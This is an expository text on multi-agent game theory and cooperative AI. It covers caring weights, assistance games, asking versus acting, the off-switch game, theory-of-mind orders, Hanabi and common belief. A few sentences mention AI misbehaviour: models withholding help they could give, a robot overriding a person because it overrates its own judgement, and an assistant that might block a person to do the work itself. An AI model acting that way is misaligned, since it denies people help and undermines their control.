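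Bob can learn more if he has just refused to give Alice anything. If she gives anyway, she is probably an altruist. If she refuses, she may be selfish, or she may be a reciprocator who now doubts that Bob is one. Her refusal is therefore weaker evidence of selfishness than it would have been at the start, but Bob can only see this if he considers what Alice believes about him.

The selfish players in this model consider only the current payoff, so a gift is strong evidence of goodwill. A more patient selfish player would pay 1 now if she expected to receive 3 later, so her gift would not show that she cared about Bob. A gift that costs more than she could hope to get back, such as one in the last round, would be better evidence. Costly signals can also make an agent who cares about Bob look selfish if she can't afford the gift.

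If Bob only needs to predict Alice, he may not have to know whether she is a patient selfish player or a reciprocator, because both will keep giving as long as they expect enough in return. They start to behave differently when the relationship is about to end, which is when Bob has the least time left to learn from the difference.

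## Acting on another agent's preferences

An agent that knows what someone wants must still decide how to act on that knowledge. A robot that watches a person every morning can infer that the person wants coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot should then want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself. A café's pricing program could use the same inference to raise prices at eight o'clock. An agent may also know what would help and do nothing, as some language models do even when they would lose nothing by helping.

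The two friends choosing between Bach and Stravinsky illustrate the main options. If they go together, each gets 2 from their own favourite concert and 1 from the other's favourite, and if they split up, each gets 0. Suppose the Bach lover knows what her friend prefers.

- She can use his preference only to predict him. If she expects him to go to Stravinsky whatever she does, she goes too, because 1 is better than 0.
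- She can look for an outcome that both prefer. Either concert together is better than splitting up, so she suggests that they settle on one.
- She can adopt his goal as her own, and choose Stravinsky because it gives him 2.
- She can give his payoff some weight alongside her own.
- She can bargain. If they toss a coin to pick the concert, each gets 1.5 on average.

Adopting the other agent's goal can backfire if both agents do it. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend a concert together, but she prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky. If each goes to the concert the other prefers, they end up at different concerts and both get a payoff of 0.

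### Giving the other's payoff some weight

An agent that cares partly about another agent maximises this utility:

own payoff + α × other's payoff

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it counts both payoffs equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier, its utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 + α | −0.5 + 1.5α |
| Agent defects | 1.5 − 0.5α | 0 |

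In both columns, cooperating is better than defecting by 1.5α − 0.5. The two are equally good when α is 1/3. Above 1/3, the agent cooperates whatever the other agent does, so it doesn't need to predict the other's choice.

The threshold is the same as the one for reciprocity in repeated games, because in both cases cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other agent's by 1.5. An agent can have reason to cooperate because it cares about the other or because it expects cooperation in return, and the two reasons add up. Suppose α and the other agent's reciprocity are both 0.2, so that neither is enough alone. Together, each act of cooperation loses the agent 0.5, brings back 0.3, and raises the other's payoff by 1.4 after subtracting what the other loses by cooperating more in return. The agent counts that 1.4 as 0.28, so it gains 0.08 overall and cooperates.

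Researchers measure this threshold in different ways. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add to each agent's payoff a share of everyone's total payoff, including the agent's own. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest share that makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies agents that exchange part of their rewards, and defines the threshold as the largest share they can keep while still resolving the dilemma.

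| What each agent maximises | Requirement for cooperation here |
|---|---|
| Own payoff + α × other's payoff | α of at least 1/3 |
| Own payoff + α × total payoff | α of at least 1/2 |
| s × own payoff + (1 − s) × other's payoff | s of at most 3/4 |

A weight of 0.4 is therefore large enough if it applies to the other agent's payoff, but too small if it applies to the total. A developer who copies a weight from a paper needs to check which formula it was used in.

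The required share of the total also depends on the number of agents. In Apt and Schäfer's Prisoner's Dilemma for several players, it falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/11 with five, because each cooperator benefits everyone else. In their public goods game, a central authority multiplies all contributions and divides the result equally. If it doubles the contributions, the required share rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each player gets back less of their own contribution.

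In some games, such as one version of the tragedy of the commons, no finite weight on the group's payoff is enough to bring agents all the way to the best group outcome, though a large weight can bring them close. When everyone is using the resource at the best level for the group, taking slightly more reduces the group's payoff very little but still benefits the taker.

Developers usually can't calculate the threshold for a game with many steps. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) presents a method for estimating it by first training selfish agents, then gradually raising the share of reward they exchange until they cooperate.

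### What a caring agent loses

An agent with α = 0.5 keeps cooperating even against a selfish agent that always defects. After ten rounds, the cooperating agent has −5 and the selfish agent has 15.

Training won't correct this if it rewards the agent for its own utility, which includes the other agent's gain. In each round, the caring agent counts −0.5 for itself and 0.75 for the other's gain, for a total of 0.25, compared with 0 for defecting. But the person who deployed the agent loses 0.5 per round and may not agree that this is better.

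One remedy is to make the weight depend on the other agent, like the reciprocator in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' giving game. The threshold for giving is again 1/3, because a gift takes 1 from the giver's payoff and adds 3 to the recipient's. Suppose Bob's weight on Alice's payoff equals his confidence that she is a reciprocator. He starts at 50%, so he gives, but one refusal lowers his confidence to 9% and he stops. He gives to a selfish player for at most a round or two, but he may also give up on a good partner who refused by mistake.

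### Sharing a goal that only the person knows

An assistant is a special case because its developer wants it to adopt the goal of the person it helps completely, but it doesn't know exactly what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a game between a person and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Later researchers usually call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

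Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if nobody were watching, whereas in an assistance game the person has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

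| She makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Two staples would be her best choice if she were working alone, but making them would give the robot an exaggerated impression of her preference. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to teach the robot. In the best joint solution, she does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she was exactly indifferent.

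The theory was hard to apply at first because the computation required grows quickly with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is rational. This made it possible to solve larger problems, in which the simulated person taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

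### When to help, ask or wait

An assistant that is unsure of the goal has to decide whether it knows enough to act. Suppose help is worth +1 if the assistant has read the goal correctly and −1 if it hasn't, minus 0.2 for the effort of helping in either case. If p is the probability that it is right, the expected value of helping is p − (1 − p) − 0.2 = 2p − 1.2, so the assistant should help only if p is above 60%. If a mistake were worth −5 instead of −1, the threshold would rise to about 87%.

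Suppose that, besides helping or doing nothing, the assistant can ask a question that always reveals the goal but lowers the payoff by 0.1. Asking and then helping yields 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is better than helping immediately unless p is above 95%.

In some tasks the person can undo a mistake before it does harm. Suppose a correction also lowers the final value by 0.1 and tells the assistant what to do instead. If the first attempt is wrong, the final value is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5, because each of the two attempts to help subtracts 0.2.

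| Confidence | Do nothing | Help, mistakes permanent | Ask, then help | Help, mistakes reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 98% | 0 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

If mistakes are reversible, the assistant should act without asking once it is about 67% confident. An assistant that uses the same confidence threshold for every action will ask too often when working on drafts and too rarely before deleting files.

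The assistant may also be able to propose an action and let the person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this choice simply, with a robot that can act, switch itself off, or leave the decision to a person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the value of switching off at zero. With the numbers above and a confidence of 70%, acting is worth 0.2. Leaving the decision to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, because she allows the action when it would help and stops it otherwise.

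The robot's reason to defer depends on how uncertain it is and how good the person's judgement is. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring. If it is 90% confident and the person decides wrongly a quarter of the time, deferring is worth 0.51 and acting 0.6. A robot that underestimates the person's judgement, or overestimates its own, may therefore override her when it shouldn't.

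In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a language-model assistant that decides when to ask the user a clarifying question. It lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

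REVOIR was tested on cooking tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked questions. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as the assistant that always asked, using an eleventh of the questions.

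In a separate question-answering task where users could correct answers, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications in total than the other methods because it could sometimes answer first and wait for a correction. However, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and language models simulated all the users.

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants doesn't always need to ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that three language models asked more often when they were less sure which piece a person meant. This is usually sensible, but if two mugs are identical, the assistant doesn't need to know which one the person means. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that methods that ask in order to reduce uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions.

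### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem than earlier researchers had attempted. In its version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from one of more than 10^400 possible plans, and the assistant can't see which one. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

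PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's attempts to build were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from acting on it. Their assistant's neural network has four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house
- the person's likely next action
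- promising actions for the assistant
- the total reward it can expect from the current position

During training, the assistant uses these outputs to simulate possible futures and choose actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. It learns from games with a simulated person that the researchers modelled on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The table shows how it performed with this simulated person on houses it had not seen in training.

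| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant. They gave AssistanceZero an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest, so it had learned to use corrections to infer what the person wanted to build.

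The imitating assistant had only nine sessions of a human helper to learn from, so more data might have narrowed the gap. AssistanceZero's success depended on which simulated person it trained with. Assistants that trained with a near-perfect builder did worst when the researchers paired them with other simulated people, because real people build more slowly and make mistakes.

The shared reward was also important for safety. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding a PPO assistant only for blocks it placed or removed itself, which helped it learn a little. They warn that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so it could do the work instead.

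### Training agents to care about each other

In groups where nobody is an assistant, researchers have often added a concern for others to each agent's reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of fairness from economics. With two agents, the utility is:

own payoff − e × (amount by which the other is ahead) − g × (amount by which the agent is ahead)

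The researchers informally call the first penalty envy and the second guilt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 − 2g, so it prefers to cooperate if g is above 1/4. Against a defector, it gets −0.5 − 2e by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it defects. An agent with g above 1/4 therefore has to predict what the other agent will do, unlike an agent with a fixed α above 1/3.

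Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two longer games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river. Envy worked best in Harvest, where even one envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, although the fines wasted much of the group's reward. Agents without guilt or envy struggled to connect taking an apple now with a shortage later. Guilt and envy gave agents an immediate signal, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed it.

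Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because the group cooperated only when every agent had guilt. Guilt restrains an agent that is ahead of the others, but gives it no reason to respond when another agent gets ahead.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a social value orientation, a term from psychology for how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive, prosocial and altruistic orientations as examples. McKee and colleagues represent the orientation as an angle, where 0° is a preference for keeping all the reward, 45° for dividing it equally, and 90° for giving it all to others. Each agent receives its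 ordinary reward minus a penalty for any difference between its preferred angle and the angle of the actual division.

Researchers trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and a version of Harvest. The equality score runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all agents get the same amount.

| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
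|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists produced a lot but shared it unevenly, with most of them working for others while a few took the apples. They faced the same problem as the two friends who each go to the other's favourite concert and so miss each other. The altruists solved it because a few agents accepted what everyone wanted to give away.

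McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the varied populations' better results. The evidence for this is incomplete, because they didn't train a population in which every agent was at 75°. At an average of 45°, where they tested both varied and uniform populations, diversity made little difference to total reward. The 75° agents may have done well mainly because their preferences strongly favored others' rewards while still giving some value to their own.

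### Caring without seeing rewards

These methods give each agent direct access to the others' rewards, which a real agent seldom has. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this access in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. This implements the simulation theory of mind, and the estimate can be used in any of the social preferences above. During training, the agents still need to see what the others observe and do.

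The method worked well in Escape Room, where three of five agents must each lose 1 point to pull a lever before anyone at the door can receive 10. Selfish learners never pulled it. The best agents with self-based estimates reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards, but the same agents pulled the lever every time. Agents given a running record of who had gained in earlier episodes shared the lever-pulling more evenly, but their total fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

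In Cleanup, the most productive group was made up of agents that saw the true rewards and simply wanted the others to do well. They collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that combined inequity aversion with self-based estimates collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

Mohamed and colleagues compare the groups by Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean that is low if any agent gets very little. The inequity-averse group scored 270 and the more productive group scored 70. But the inequity-averse agents also estimated their own and others' future rewards, so the result doesn't show that self-based estimates are fairer than true rewards. Without the estimates of future reward, an agent that had just eaten an apple would look far better off than one that was cleaning, even though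 the cleaner would soon have apples too. When agents could see only part of the map, these estimates became misleading and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed.

In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most. The method also assumes that agents value the same things. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the rest, they ate about as many as the others. Agents that saw the true rewards didn't give them more either. The method wouldn't work for an agent that values something completely different, such as a clean river for its own sake, because the others would have no experience of that reward to apply.

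### Whose preferences count, and how to compare them

In an assistance game, the assistant adopts the goal of one person, its principal. An assistant that books the last table in a restaurant for her serves her perfectly but gives no weight to the next customer's wishes. If two such assistants negotiate, each is as selfish as its principal wants it to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of several people with competing goals to future work. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a person and her assistant a "vertical" problem and coordination between principals a "horizontal" one. Solving the vertical problem doesn't settle how much weight the assistant should give to anyone else.

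To give everyone equal weight, an agent needs a common unit for comparing one person's enjoyment with another's. Behaviour can show which concert each friend prefers, but it doesn't provide that unit. Suppose the Stravinsky lover measures his payoffs on a scale ten times larger, or exaggerates them tenfold, so that they become 20 for Stravinsky and 10 for Bach. An agent that adds up the payoffs now always chooses Stravinsky, with a total of 21 against 12, although neither friend's preferences have changed.

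One solution from bargaining theory is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over having no agreement. Multiplying one person's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. For the two friends, a fair coin toss between the concerts gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while choosing either concert for certain gives 2 × 1 = 2.

The result now depends on what each person would get without an agreement. If the Bach lover could get 1 by going alone, she would gain 1 from going to Bach together and 0 from going to Stravinsky together, and the product of their gains would be highest if they always went to Bach. She therefore has a reason to claim that she would enjoy going alone even if she wouldn't, because an agent that bargains fairly but relies on false claims will reward the person who made them.

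## Reasoning about how the other agent reasons

The Bach lover who exaggerates how much she would enjoy going to a concert alone is counting on her friend to believe her. If he expects her to exaggerate, he will discount what she says, and if she expects that, she may exaggerate more. Researchers call beliefs about other agents' beliefs recursive because they can nest indefinitely.

Recursive beliefs matter even when agents want the same thing. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, both on the north side. They can pass if one moves to the south side and the other stays. Each driver expects the other to keep going straight, so both move over and collide on the south side. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show how two agents can fail even though each takes the other into account. If both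 drivers had thought one step further and foreseen that the other would move over, both would have stayed and collided on the north side.

### Orders of theory of mind

An agent's theory-of-mind order is the number of layers in its reasoning about the other agent. An agent of order 0 doesn't model the other at all and treats it as part of the surroundings. Higher orders follow from two rules:

- prediction at order k = what an agent of order k − 1 would do in the other's place
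- action at order k = best response to that prediction

| Driver's order | What the driver expects of the other | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No prediction | Goes straight |
| 1 | Goes straight | Moves over |
| 2 | Moves over | Goes straight |
| 3 | Goes straight | Moves over |

The drivers who collided were both of order 1. Each assumed that the other was of order 0, and each was wrong.

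Economists use almost the same recursion and call it level-k reasoning. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, explains it with the beauty contest, a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A naive level-0 player might pick 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. As the level rises, the choice approaches 0, the Nash equilibrium.

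People's first guesses cluster near 37. If that is the average, the winning number is about 25, so the level-2 guess of 22 beats both the shallower 33 and the deeper 15. The equilibrium guess of 0 does worst of the four. Teo cites an experiment in which advanced language models guessed about 18, which is too deep for a human crowd. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, which is more realistic when people in a group reason to different depths.

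### Why exact recursion becomes intractable

The drivers could both see the road, but recursion becomes harder when agents have observed different things, because each then has to estimate what the other knows. The standard model of a single agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability for every possible state of the world, updates them after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-run reward. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to the interactive POMDP, in which the agent also keeps probabilities for possible models of the other agent. Such a model can include the other agent's preferences, its beliefs about the world and its models of the first agent.

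In their example, one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives −100. An agent can also listen, which subtracts 1 from its reward, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, it is 85% sure that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so it should listen again. After a second growl from the left, it is 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7.

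Now suppose a second agent is playing, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever either agent opens a door. Once the second agent opens a door, the growls the first agent has already heard no longer help it locate the tiger. If the first agent treats the second as noise, it can only assume that doors open now and then. But by modeling the second agent, it can infer that the other has probably heard growls too and may be about to act, so a faint creak is likely to be a door opening.

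Reasoning about how another agent reasons can take a lot of computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers M possible models of the other at each level, solving an interactive POMDP of depth l is equivalent to solving roughly M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about 10 problems at depth one and 1,000 at depth three. Even when the number of steps is limited, no known algorithm solves all ordinary POMDPs efficiently, and without a limit no algorithm can solve them all. The memory required also grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) mentions an approximate method that found good solutions for five agents in total when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

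Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stop the recursion at a chosen depth, where the lowest level treats the other agent as noise. As a result, an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated one. More computing power can't remove this limit entirely, because a perfect model of the other agent would have to include that agent's model of the first. This leads to a self-reference problem much like the one that prevents any program from deciding whether every other program will eventually stop.

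### When two agents' orders don't fit

Mu and colleagues measured what happens when agents reason to different depths. They built agents on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, and gave each a fixed depth of reasoning, or order. Before acting, an agent of order 1 or 2 predicted its partner's behavior by simulating a partner one order lower.

In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds. Each earns 5 points in every round when their choices differ and nothing otherwise, so the maximum is 75. In one version, each agent sees only its partner's last choice, and they start from a round in which both chose the same option, say A. An order-0 agent switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches.

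Two agents of order 1 therefore stay with A in every round and score 0. Two agents of order 0 keep switching together and also score 0. When an agent of order 0 is paired with one of order 1, their choices differ from the first round on, and they score 75.

The other tasks took place on grids. In two navigation games, each agent had to reach its own goal without blocking the other, and in the narrower one an agent had to step away from its goal to let the other pass. In a symmetrical Overcooked-AI kitchen, the agents had to cook and deliver an onion soup. The table gives the average points or time steps across both role assignments. Failures count as the maximum time, 30 steps for navigation and 100 for cooking.

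| Orders of the pair | Choosing differently (points) | Navigation, wide (steps) | Navigation, narrow (steps) | Overcooked-AI (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50 |

Pairs whose orders differed by one did far better than other pairs in every task. When agents in the choosing game instead saw how often the partner had picked each option, some of those other pairs scored between 11 and 22 points. Their counts of A and B evened out as they alternated, and the model's choices became random enough to succeed occasionally.

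Mu and colleagues conclude that orders should be adjacent. In the choosing game, though, order 2 leads to the same actions as order 0, so the pair only needs one odd order and one even order. An agent of order 3 would do as well with order 0 as an agent of order 1 does. An agent needs to predict its partner's action correctly, and knowing the partner's order is only one way to do that. When orders 1 and 2 meet, the agent of order 1 misjudges how its partner reasons but still predicts its action correctly, and the pair scores 75.

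The effect also weakens when there are several good responses. Mu and colleagues added a third option, so that two of the three choices were good responses to any choice by the partner, and made the model's answers more random. Two agents of order 1 then averaged 54 points, while an agent of order 1 paired with one of order 2 averaged 47 or 61, depending on which agent had which role.

### An agent that estimates its partner's order

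Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that keeps three hypotheses about its partner, one each for orders 0, 1 and 2. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1. In the version that uses the Hedge algorithm, the agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the weights and responds to the action that hypothesis predicts. After seeing what the partner did, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong by exp(−1), or about 0.37.

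Suppose both agents have just chosen A and the partner, an order-1 agent, stays with A. The order-0 and order-2 hypotheses both predicted a switch.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Share before | Weight after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 1 | 33% | 0.37 | 21% |
| Order 1 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 58% |
| Order 2 | 1 | 33% | 0.37 | 21% |

Once the two agents choose differently, all three hypotheses predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so coordination continues even if the adaptive agent hasn't identified the order. These probabilities imply that the adaptive agent should lose about one round, or 5 points, with a partner of order 1, but only about 2 points with a partner of order 0 or 2, because two of the three hypotheses then predict correctly from the start. The measured averages were 70 points with order 1 and about 73 with orders 0 and 2.

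A second version always follows the hypothesis with the fewest errors. It did slightly better with partners of order 0 and 2, scoring the full 75, but two copies of it scored 0 together. Both first assumed the other was of order 0 and stayed with A, then both concluded it was of order 1 and switched, and they kept changing hypotheses at the same time. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 because their random choices soon differed.

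The advantage over conventional methods is less clear. When Mu and colleagues mixed several kinds of agent in Overcooked-AI, the two adaptive versions averaged 48 and 49 steps per soup, and an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a varied population also averaged 49.

### Hanabi

In the choosing game, agents reason about each other's next move. The card game Hanabi adds the problem of working out why somebody chose an action. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test of cooperation for AI. Two to five players try to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all of another player's cards of one colour or number. The team starts with eight hints and can give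 at most 29 in a game, so players can't describe every card in full.

Suppose nobody has played a red card yet, and Alice tells Bob which of his cards is red. The hint doesn't give the number, but Bob knows that hints are scarce and that Alice can see the number, so she would have little reason to mention the card unless he could play it. Only a red 1 can be played at this point, so he concludes that the card is a red 1. Alice chose the hint because she expected him to reason this way.

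Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. Suppose Carol holds the red 2, the red 1 hasn't been played, and the white stack is ready for a 2. Alice tells Carol that she has a 2, and Carol will probably take it for the white 2 and play it. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, can see that her card is red and that she is about to make a mistake. He reasons that Alice must have seen this too, so her hint makes sense only if he has the red 1. He plays his newest card, which makes Carol's 2 playable. One hint gets two cards played, but only because Bob considered what Alice expected Carol to believe.

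*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that neither k-level reasoning nor cognitive hierarchies produced agents that worked well with independently trained partners. But *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) succeeded with a related approach. Its first level relies only on what hints literally reveal, and each further level interprets actions as if the level below had chosen them.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) made ordinary k-level reasoning work by changing the training schedule. Level 0 plays at random, so its hints carry no hidden meaning, and each higher level learns to respond to the one below. When the researchers trained the levels one after another, each adapted too closely to a finished partner and picked up private conventions. A level-5 agent scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with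 level-4 agents from other training runs. When they trained all the levels together, the lower ones kept changing, and the score with agents from other runs rose to 23.2.

| Agent | Score with independently trained agents of the same kind | Score with an agent that imitates human players |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Level 2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Level 3 | 20.7 | 13.4 |
| Level 4 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
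| Level 5 | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Best response to all levels | 23.3 | 16.6 |

More levels of reasoning help here because the agents at each level give those one level up more to interpret. The last agent trained with agents from every level, mostly the highest, and performed better than all of them with both kinds of partner.

Language models can play Hanabi without special training, but less well than experienced people or specialised programs. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, and the best averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people and above 23 for specialised programs with search. Part of the problem was keeping track of the game. When four of the best models had to work out for themselves what each player knew, instead of receiving deductions from the game software, their scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7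 points. The models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind today's best, so current scores may be higher.

More recent evidence on recursion is mixed. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports that models usually chose an action of the right depth when the prompt included the other player's level. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports that four frontier models averaged 73.5% at order 1 and 20.0% at order 4 on questions that truly require nested beliefs, and that people struggled too.

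### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common belief is defined the same way, with "believes" in place of "knows". Common knowledge is hard to achieve through unreliable messages. If Alice texts Bob to propose a meeting, she can't be sure he has seen the text until he replies, and he can't be sure she has seen his reply until she answers. However many confirmations they exchange, whoever sent the last one can't be sure the other has seen it.

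Many theorists thought that joint behaviour requires common belief, because each participant acts only if the others will too. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue that it requires less. In their example, General Y finds an enemy camp but has to move on before General Z arrives. She sets traps along the enemy's escape route and leaves a soldier behind to inform Z. The next morning, she gives up hope after receiving a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, learns of the traps, and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. The generals won together, although they never both believed in the plan at the same time.

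The generals had action-stamped common belief, in which only each agent's beliefs at the time it acts matter. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would do his part later and would know about hers. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had done her part and had expected him to do his. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that this kind of belief is necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour, if joint behaviour means that each agent, whenever it acts, believes that everyone will do their part.

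The proof also shows that the agents don't have to work through the layers of belief one by one. If a rule guarantees that nobody acts without this belief, and the rule holds in every situation the agents consider possible, the nested beliefs follow. A team can therefore rely on shared training or a protocol instead of deep recursion.

The distinction could matter to a rescue robot. Suppose rescuers enter a collapsed building and brace the roof so that a robot can remove it. They expect the robot within three hours, but it takes eight. The robot can't rule out that the rescuers have given up on it, so there is no common belief in the plan. If it required common belief, it would refuse to start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. The weaker condition lets it begin, because the rescuers believed in the plan when they braced the roof.

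Agents that must act at exactly the same time still need full common belief under this definition. But the definition requires complete confidence, which many tasks don't need. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, for example, a hunter should go after the stag if the other hunter is more than 55% likely to join.

### How depth can destroy cooperation

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, deeper reasoning can leave both players worse off. With ten rounds and the payoffs used earlier, each round is worth 1 to each player if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Nothing follows the tenth round, so a selfish player defects in it. If both will defect in round ten whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction.

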